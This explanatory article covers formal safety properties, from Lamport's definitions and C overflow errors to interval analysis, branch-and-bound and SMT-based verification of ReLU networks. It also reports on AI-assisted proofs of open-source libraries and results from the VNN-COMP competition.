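# Safety properties in machine learning systems and in traditional software

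## Safety properties, overflow errors and neural networks

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens while a program runs, such as a write outside the block of memory the program set aside for its data, or a sum too large for its number format. Computer scientists have had a precise definition since the 1980s, and they have built verifiers, which try to prove that the bad thing cannot happen on any input. More recently, researchers have applied the same definition to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Parts of the older theory apply to networks almost unchanged, but others do not, often because of details in the original definition.

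### Runs, bad things and good things

The term "safety property" comes from work on programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in far too many orders to test one by one, so a program that has passed every test may still fail occasionally for no visible reason. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (1977) offered a practical way to prove such programs correct and divided the properties to prove into two kinds. A safety property states that "something will not happen", while a liveness property states that something must happen.

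Lamport's worked example is a buffer that can hold up to b messages. A producer process puts messages in, and a consumer process takes them out. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the safety property is that 0 ≤ n ≤ b at every moment of every run, so the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. The property doesn't require any message to get through, so a producer that stays idle forever satisfies it.

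In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport traces safety and liveness to Robert Floyd, who showed in 1967 how to prove partial correctness and termination for single-process programs. Partial correctness means that if a program starts in a state that satisfies a precondition, it can stop only in a state that satisfies a postcondition. For a square-root routine, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the output squared is within a small margin of the input. Termination means that the program eventually stops. Lamport generalised partial correctness into safety and termination into liveness because few of the multiprocess programs in question were supposed to stop. The names came from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems, in which "safety" meant one particular safety property and "liveness"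 was not a correctness property.

The 1977 wording was informal. Lamport defined safety formally in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a slightly more general version along with the first formal definition of liveness. They treat a run (one execution of a program) as an infinite sequence of states σ = s₀s₁s₂…, with one indivisible step from each state to the next. If a run stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences, the acceptable ones, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

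Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if and only if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite sequence of states β.

In words: if a run violates P, there is a point in it after which every continuation also violates P.

The formula implies that the bad thing happens at an identifiable step i, so a recording of the run up to that step is complete evidence of the violation. It also implies that the bad thing is irremediable. Nothing the program does later can undo it, because β ranges over all sequences of states, including ones the program could never produce. For example, a program that overwrites a byte it does not own has broken the rule against doing so, even if it restores the byte a microsecond later.

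By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. The good thing that P requires can therefore still happen, however long it has failed to.

Suppose a program should print the larger of two numbers. If it is given 9 and 4, prints 4 and stops, the run started in a state that satisfies the precondition and ended in one that breaks the postcondition. This violates partial correctness, a safety property, and the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, when the program stops. Now suppose the program runs forever without printing anything. It still satisfies partial correctness, because it never stops with a wrong answer. It violates termination, but no finite part of the run shows this, because the program could still print the answer and stop at the next step.

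The distinction affects what evidence is needed to show a violation. Under the *Call for Participation* for SV-COMP, the largest annual contest for software verifiers, a finite run is enough to refute memory safety, but a counterexample to termination is an infinite run. A tool has to present that infinite run as a finite path to a program location that the run then revisits forever.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The program answers eventually" is a liveness property, but "the program answers within ten seconds" is a safety property, because once ten seconds have passed without an answer, no later answer can satisfy the requirement. Many requirements that a program do something good are safety properties because they include a deadline.

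Most real requirements combine the two. Total correctness, for instance, is partial correctness together with termination. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the proof takes P̄, the smallest safety property that contains P, and L, the set of all runs except those in P̄ but not in P. The runs in both P̄ and L are then exactly those in P. L must be a liveness property because, if it excluded every continuation of some finite beginning, removing those continuations from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof typically uses a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

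Almost anything can count as the bad thing in a safety property. Alpern and Schneider require only that it be discrete, meaning that it happens at a definite point. One of their examples of a safety property is "the value of x differs in any two successive states", so the bad thing is x keeping its value for one step. They also concede that nobody can prove a definition of safety or liveness correct, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts". The mathematics can start only after it is settled which runs are unacceptable. The rules of the programming language largely determine this for the two errors below, but somebody has to decide it for a neural network.

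### Two overflows in C

A buffer overflow is a read or write outside the block of memory that a program has reserved for some data. David Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper for the committee that maintains the language, uses an example of two lines:

```c
int a[5];
a[x] = 0;
```

The first line reserves room for five integers, in positions 0 to 4. The second writes a zero into position x. If x is 42, the zero lands somewhere else in memory. The safety property that this breaks is a condition on the program's state: whenever execution reaches the second line,

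0 ≤ x < 5.

An array index must be at least 0 and less than the array's length. This condition depends only on the current state. Lamport points out that this loses no generality, because any safety property becomes a condition on single states if one adds variables that record the relevant history.

C itself performs no such check because, as Svoboda explains, comparing every access against the array's valid range, and keeping track of those ranges, would slow the program down. So the C standard classes an out-of-range write as undefined behaviour, meaning that it imposes no requirements on what happens next. The *Secure by Design Alert*, issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the FBI, says that in practice such flaws tend to corrupt data, expose sensitive data, cause crashes and allow unauthorised code to run. Attackers often use them to first gain access to an organisation's network.

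Compilers, which translate C into machine instructions, may also generate code on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. If a programmer writes the assignment above and then tests `if (x > 5)`, the compiler can remove the test, because the condition could be true only if the write had already gone out of bounds. It can even remove a test that comes before the write. Both removals are legitimate only if the code inside the test has no observable effect, such as printing a message. A program's behaviour is undefined after the first memory violation on a path, which makes that violation irremediable in a quite literal sense, so SV-COMP's organisers ignore any later ones on the same path.

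Arithmetic overflow takes one line:

```c
int sum = p + q;
```

An `int` on most machines has 32 bits and holds whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, limits that C programmers write as `INT_MIN` and `INT_MAX`. The safety property is that, whenever execution reaches this line,

INT_MIN ≤ p + q ≤ INT_MAX,

where the plus sign stands for ordinary addition with unlimited room. SV-COMP writes the requirement as `G ! overflow`, where G is short for "globally" and the exclamation mark for "not": at every step of every run, no overflow.

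A program cannot protect itself by computing the sum and then looking at it, because computing the sum is already the violation. Svoboda describes a common bug of this sort, the test `if (x + 1 > x)`, which can fail only if the addition overflows and which many compilers therefore delete. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute, recommends a comparison that stays within range itself:

```c
if ((q > 0 && p > INT_MAX - q) ||
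    (q < 0 && p < INT_MIN - q)) {
  /* handle the error */
} else {
  sum = p + q;
}
```

If a program uses an overflowed sum as an array index or as the amount of memory to request, the arithmetic overflow can cause a buffer overflow. SEI warns that an attacker can use the two together to execute arbitrary code.

Some overflows are legal in C. For unsigned integers, which hold no negative numbers, the standard requires results to wrap around, like an odometer. Svoboda's example multiplies 2,000,000,000 by 4 and then divides by 4, which gives 926,258,176 in 32-bit unsigned arithmetic. The program follows the standard, and it satisfies SV-COMP's overflow property, which covers only signed types. Anyone who wanted the original number back would still call the result a bug. Even for overflow, somebody had to decide what counts as a violation.

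### Safety and harm

Safety in everyday speech and most of engineering differs from the formal sense. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Nancy Leveson defines it as the "absence of losses", including death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure. The formal definition specifies a set of acceptable runs and makes no reference to losses. An overflow in a video game's score counter therefore violates a safety property even though it injures nobody. A rocket that never leaves the launch pad satisfies the property that it never veers off its flight path, but its mission fails, which is a loss under Leveson's definition.

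The maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows how hard it can be to separate the two senses. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software tried to convert a floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, but the number was larger than the format's maximum of 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that those three either had physical limits or had a large margin, but they were wrong about one of them, the horizontal bias. The unit's design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, and nobody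 had tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory.

This is an arithmetic overflow like the one above, and it violates a safety property. But according to the Board, the overflow alone did not cause the mission to fail. The unit detected the error and followed its specification, which required the processor to shut down after any exception. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. This left the rocket without usable attitude data. In the Board's view, the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates instead. The specification required the step that led to the failure, so a verifier checking the unit against that specification would not have flagged the shutdown.

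Software can therefore violate a formal safety property without causing harm, and software that meets its specification can still be harmful. When verification researchers call a neural network safe, they mean that it satisfies a particular formally specified property.

### What a trained network computes

A neural network of the simplest kind, a feed-forward network, is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. It does so in layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by a table of weights aᵢⱼ, a list of constants bᵢ (the biases) and an activation function. Given inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the layer first computes weighted sums,

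zᵢ = bᵢ + aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + …,

and then applies the activation function to each. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the larger of 0 and z, so that negative sums become zero and positive ones pass through unchanged. The results are the inputs of the next layer. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU.

One of Bollig's examples has two inputs, three values in the middle and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

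y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

This network computes the larger of its two inputs. h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, and h₁ adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if x₁ is smaller. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the values of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1, 2 and 0, so the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

The weights here are all 1, −1 or 0, and each has an explainable purpose. For networks in practical use, by contrast, developers choose the number and size of the layers, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a large collection of examples. Training stops when the accuracy is good enough. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, observe that developers tune this process by trial and error and that, though effective, it gives no formal guarantee about the resulting network.

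Bollig's next example has the same shape and less tidy weights, of the sort that training tends to leave behind:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

This network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the first network. A safety property can make that impression precise. Its precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and its postcondition is that the output is within 1 of the larger input. All three tests pass, but the property is false, because the inputs 100 and 0 produce middle values of 33, 0 and 103 and an output of 107.9. The result for −5 and −3 is even odder, 0.07 where the larger input is −3, but it does not violate the property because the precondition excludes negative inputs.

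Safety properties of networks usually have this form. Manino and colleagues write it as

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out,

where f is the network, D_in the set of inputs that the precondition allows and D_out the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. It is often convenient to name the forbidden outputs instead. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the case of a network that guides an autonomous system: the precondition describes a situation in which the system is close to an obstacle, and the postcondition names the action it must avoid so as not to collide.

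This is Floyd's partial correctness again, and the 1985 definition covers it unchanged. A run of a feed-forward network starts with an input, passes through the layers in order and ends with an output. There are no loops, so the run always terminates, and a wrong output is a bad thing that happens at an identifiable moment, the last step. Liveness properties become relevant again when a network acts as a controller and chooses one action after another. Bollig mentions, for example, the requirement that a variable that has crossed a critical threshold must later fall back below it. As with any other program, this is a liveness property unless there is a time limit, which makes it a safety property.

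Whether a neural network is a program depends partly on how "program" is defined. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, says that it is, and concludes that decades of work on proving properties of programs should carry over. Bollig says that a network is not a program in the usual sense, because a machine trains it, but that it follows a precise sequence of instructions and is therefore a possible subject for proof. They agree on the mathematics. Where the instructions came from matters more when something goes wrong. A programmer who finds x out of range in `a[x] = 0` can look for the line that set x and ask what that line was for. A weight of 1.13 in a trained network can't be traced to a purpose in this way, because it is only the value the weight had when training stopped.

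## Proving that values stay in range, in programs and in networks

The write `a[x] = 0` is safe if x always lies between 0 and 4. Bollig's second network would have met its specification if its output had always stayed within 1 of the larger input. Both conditions concern the range of a computed number. Interval analysis, a method from the 1970s, can prove that such conditions hold in programs and in networks, and when it fails, it fails for the same reason in both.

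### Ranges in a program

A test runs a program on one input at a time. Interval analysis goes through the program once for all inputs together, and at each point it records the lowest and the highest value that each variable could have there. Every operation needs a rule for such pairs. The rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

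In the subtraction rule, c and d change places because a difference is smallest when the number taken away is largest.

Take a buffer with room for 16 integers, and two variables whose ranges the analyser has already worked out:

```c
int buf[16];
/* here 0 <= i <= 9 and 0 <= k <= 6 */
buf[i + k] = 0;
```

The index i + k lies in [0 + 0, 9 + 6] = [0, 15]. The buffer has positions 0 to 15, so the write always stays inside it. The same range shows that the sum cannot overflow an `int`. This single addition covers all 70 combinations of i and k, and would take no longer for 70 billion. If k can be as large as 7, the range becomes [0, 16] and the analyser reports a possible overflow. Here the report is correct, because with i = 9 and k = 7 the program writes to position 16, one place past the end.

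The analyser gets the ranges of i and k from earlier lines. After a test such as `if (k >= 0 && k <= 6)`, k lies in [0, 6]. For a loop such as `for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)`, the analyser follows the first few passes and finds [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. It then assumes that the growing bound has no limit, which gives [0, ∞), and applies the loop's test, i < 10, which cuts the range back to [0, 9]. Without the assumption, known as widening, analysing a loop of a billion passes would be no quicker than running the program. Widening also lets the analysis finish even on programs that run forever.

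Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe interval analysis as one case of abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximating what programs do. The theory starts from the set of all runs and discards detail in stages. The first stage drops the order of events and keeps only the states that are possible at each line. This loses nothing needed to check a condition on single states, such as an index being in range. The next stage replaces the set of possible values with an interval around it, which can add values that never occur. Because every value that does occur is kept at each stage, the method is sound, meaning that if every value in the enlarged set is in range, every value in the program is too.

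The added values cause false alarms. Suppose the program sets j to i and later writes to `buf[j - i]`. The index is always 0. But i and j both have the range [0, 9], and the subtraction rule gives

[0, 9] − [0, 9] = [−9, 9],

so the analyser warns of a write nine places before the start of the buffer. To get −9, i would have to be 9 and j would have to be 0 in the same run. The rule takes two ranges and has no means of recording that the two variables are always equal.

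Somebody has to examine every false alarm, so an analyser that raises thousands is of little use. Analysers can track more information, such as relationships between variables as well as their separate ranges, where this reduces false alarms enough to justify the extra work. Astrée, an analyser for embedded C code, checks aircraft software for integer and floating-point arithmetic errors and for invalid array and pointer accesses. According to Urban and Miné, it can analyse whole programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

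### The same arithmetic in a network

A feed-forward network has no loops and no arrays, only weighted sums and activation functions, so its interval analysis is simpler than a program's. It needs one more rule. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the ends of the range are enough:

ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

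y = h₁ − h₂

The safety property is that y ≥ −0.5 for every allowed input. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that range unchanged, so h₁ lies in [0, 2]. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The output y is then in [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which includes values below −0.5, so the proof fails.

This is the same false alarm as in the program. For y to be −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 1. But h₁ is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and then h₂ is 0 as well. The subtraction treats the two values as unrelated, even though they depend on the same inputs.

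A proof by cases repairs this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ is not negative, so h₂ is simply x₁ − x₂, and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

which lies in [0, 2]. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies in [0, 2]. The output is never negative, which is more than the property requires.

Because ReLU is a straight line on each side of the split, h₁ and h₂ can be written as formulas in x₁ and x₂. In the first case, where x₁ ≥ x₂, this lets the two copies of x₁ cancel. Splitting without using these formulas would not have been enough, because the separate ranges of h₁ and h₂ are still [0, 2] and [0, 1], and subtracting them still gives [−1, 2].

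Plain intervals can also prove the property if the verifier splits the input ranges instead. Halving the range of each input gives four smaller squares. In the square where x₁ is in [0.5, 1] and x₂ is in [0, 0.5], h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least −0.5. In the square where both inputs are at most 0.5, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is again at least −0.5. The lower bound on y is higher in the other two squares. Splitting works well when there are few inputs, but an image classifier may have 150,000, and halving each range just once would produce 2^150,000 boxes.

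### Linear bounds, and splitting when they are too loose

For larger networks, a verifier cannot keep an exact formula for every value, because each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds a new pair of cases. Instead, it can keep two simple formulas, one that is never above the true value and one that is never below it. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

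αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is any number from 0 to 1. On the right is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and on the left is a line that stays under the graph.

In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The input of h₁ is never negative, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

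The linear bound is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5, which is just enough to prove the property without splitting into cases. If the property had been y ≥ −0.25, the bound would have been too loose, and the verifier would have had to check the two cases separately.

Branch and bound automates that decision. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign and makes two subproblems, one where the input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. It computes tighter bounds for each, and splits again wherever the proof still fails. The proof is complete once the property is proved on every branch. Most tools also search for a counterexample, an allowed input with a forbidden output, which would disprove the property.

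The best current verifiers use much of their computation to tighten the bounds, so that they need fewer splits. One of them, α,β-CROWN, adjusts slopes such as α by gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation like the one used to train networks, and includes the conditions from each split when it computes the bounds. It does this for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Manino and colleagues call the combination of branch and bound with adjustable linear bounds the most effective current approach.

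The commonest property that such tools check is local robustness. If c is one particular input, such as a photograph, and ε is a small distance, then

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax f(x) = argmax f(c)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. Every input within distance ε of the photograph must receive the photograph's classification. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value, so the allowed inputs form a box, with one interval per pixel, just as in the example. The output condition becomes a list of inequalities: the score of the original class minus the score of each other class must stay positive. A good verifier bounds each difference directly. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting would lose the correlation between them. Whether robustness around a chosen photograph is the right thing to want is a separate matter.

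### Solvers and a collision-avoidance system

Another way to prove a range property is to look for a violation and show that none exists. Urban and Miné describe deductive verification of programs, in which a tool turns the code and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, usually an SMT solver. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. If it proves that no values satisfy "the program reaches this line and the index is out of range", the array access on that line is safe.

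A network translates into formulas just as directly. Each weighted sum is an equation. Each ReLU with input z and output h is a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

For the two-input network above, the added constraints are 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and the forbidden output, y < −0.5. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the property holds.

General-purpose solvers did badly on such formulas because they tended to split every ReLU into its two cases. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published *Reluplex*, which added rules for ReLU to the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Their solver could assign a ReLU an output that didn't match its input and repair the mismatch later. It split a ReLU into cases only when repairs kept failing, so it often left most of them unsplit.

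The test case was an experimental set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers.

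One of the ten properties concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching. The precondition is that the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both aircraft travelling at more than 950 feet per second. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. In the general form x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out, D_in is a five-dimensional box and D_out is the set of score lists in which some turn scores lower than "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks it was tried on. Test flights could not have proved it, because even this small box contains far too many combinations of position and speed to try.

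The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition still includes the ten properties, now with a limit of 116 seconds each.

Later tools combine solver techniques with bound computation. NeuralSAT, a competitor in VNN-COMP, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU cases leads to a contradiction, the tool records the combination and skips every later branch that contains it. It finds these contradictions by computing bounds.

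### Undecidable and NP-complete

The two problems differ in theory. No verifier can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a buffer overflow. To see why, put any memory-safe calculation in front of a write that is certain to be out of bounds:

```c
int a[5];
search();    /* any calculation at all */
a[5] = 0;    /* the last valid position is 4 */
```

This program overflows the buffer if and only if `search()` finishes. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. A real computer has finite memory, which makes the problem decidable in principle, but it has far too many possible memory states for this to help.

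Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs do. Urban and Miné conclude that any verification tool needs human help, handles only some programs, or sometimes raises a false alarm or fails to finish. Astrée sometimes raises false alarms. Proof assistants need human help because they check proofs that a person writes with some automatic assistance.

For a ReLU network, the corresponding problem is decidable. Each ReLU has two cases, and once a case is fixed for every ReLU, the whole network is a linear function, so standard algorithms can quickly check whether it reaches a forbidden output. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so checking them all always gives an answer. But one ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many combinations to check one by one.

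The *Reluplex* paper proved that finding a violation is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is easy to check, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that feature. The standard example of such a problem is satisfiability: given a formula made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", find true and false values that make every clause true. A network can encode it. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause just quoted fails only if a and c are 0 and b is 1, and the unit

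ReLU(b − a − c)

is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. Build one such unit for each clause, and let the output y₁ be 1 minus their sum. Then y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can make every clause count as true even when the formula has no solution. If a, b and c are all 0.5, for example, every clause over them counts as true. To rule out such inputs, a second output, y₂, sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the forbidden outputs are those with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, the network has a violation exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which no known method does.

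Edoardo Manino contributed 100 networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, which uses them as a benchmark to test the verifiers themselves. Half are built from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without one, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

Decidability depends on the network having a fixed number of steps, because loops make verification undecidable in networks as they do in programs. For recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly to a sequence of inputs, Bollig proves that even the emptiness problem (whether the network accepts any sequence) is undecidable.

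These results describe the worst case, and in practice the order of difficulty is nearly reversed. Astrée handles millions of lines of C, although program verification is undecidable. Manino and colleagues report that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, even though ReLU verification is decidable. This is probably because programs are far from the worst case. When an array index in a working program stays in range, it is usually because a programmer made sure it would, often with a test a few lines earlier or a loop limit, and a verifier only has to find that reason. In a trained network, an output may stay in range because of how thousands of weights happen to balance, and there may be no proof much shorter than checking the cases one by one.

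### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until 2026, the alternative to false alarms for programs without such a structure was manual proof, which took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

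The properties came from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, continually tests open-source libraries by fuzzing them, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to some part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers took 239 of these programs and turned the expected result of each into a formal statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can only sample them.

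Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. Rocq's small central part, the kernel, checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, though one still has to trust the kernel, the formal statement of the property and the model of the computer. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. EconoTimes reports that the whole project took a few weeks.

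Some of the statements were false at first because the libraries had bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proof for those libraries applies to the patched versions.

The guarantee has fairly strict limits. It covers only the 239 entry points, so another program that calls the same library differently may still crash it. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, which excludes the interleaving problems that first led Lamport to define safety properties. It assumes a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux running on a RISC-V processor, whereas most desktop computers and servers use other designs. With some exceptions, the proofs show that a library does not crash, which is much weaker than showing that its answers are right. One exception that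 OpenNET mentions is the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, which Claude proved to conform to the published standard.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most personal computers. The project also combines language models with expert guidance. Leip's reason for working on compiled code is that a proof about C source code does not cover errors that the compiler introduces, which applies to the 123 libraries too. Urban and Miné describe how the DO-178C standard for aircraft software handles the same problem. Under that standard, a check on the source code counts for the finished program only if the developers have also certified the compilation.

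None of this contradicts Rice's theorem. Urban and Miné wrote in 2021 that only the user's ingenuity, time and dedication limit what one can prove with a proof assistant. A language model can now do much of the work that required these, but it is still not guaranteed to find a proof. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of the programs for which Claude did not find a proof.

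### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best evidence about networks comes from VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, while the 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems.

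α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. Second was vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language models. PyRAT, in third place, is an abstract-interpretation tool like Astrée, and it keeps track of relationships between values by means of zonotopes, shapes with paired parallel sides that fit more closely than boxes. A deliberately simple entry named SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without any splitting, finished ninth, ahead of four other tools.

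A "holds" verdict in this competition is weaker evidence than a Rocq proof. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers often don't know the correct answer. They can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but they count a "holds" answer as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, another entrant, returns "holds" when a thorough search has found no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. To catch wrong "holds" answers, the 2026 competition included problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Even a sound tool usually proves its result for exact real numbers, and that result can fail in the rounded arithmetic computers use.

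The networks range from a few hundred parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million:

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | about 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
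| VGGNet-16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

VGGNet-16, the largest network, accounts for only 18 of the 3,618 problems, and in the easiest of them only one pixel may change. The size of the input set matters as much as the size of the network, because a narrow range of inputs leaves most ReLUs with only one possible case. In a group of problems called cersyve, by contrast, properties must hold over a controller's entire range of states, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

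Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training optimises a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. Programmers of flight software do something similar when they avoid features of C that are hard to analyse. Networks with certified training are less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed six of them to VNN-COMP 2026, reports that one classifies 57% of images correctly in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, while ordinary networks classify well over 95% correctly. For 35% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that this network's answer was right and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

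Even with this kind of training, the verifier can run out of time. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, and 2,994 remained undecided. For two of the networks, these timeouts make it impossible to tell which is more robust. With changes of up to 2 steps, the verifier proved the narrower network robust on 66.0% of images and timed out on 6.6%, so the true share is between 66.0% and 72.6%. It proved the wider network robust on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may have fewer proofs only because it is harder to verify.

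Language models are much larger than any of these. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGGNet-16, and some later models have more than a trillion. Language models are also harder to verify because they are transformers, which multiply computed values together, and straight lines approximate those products less well than they approximate a ReLU. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the ViT problems, which use transformers for images, and verification was so difficult that they cut the networks down to two or three layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

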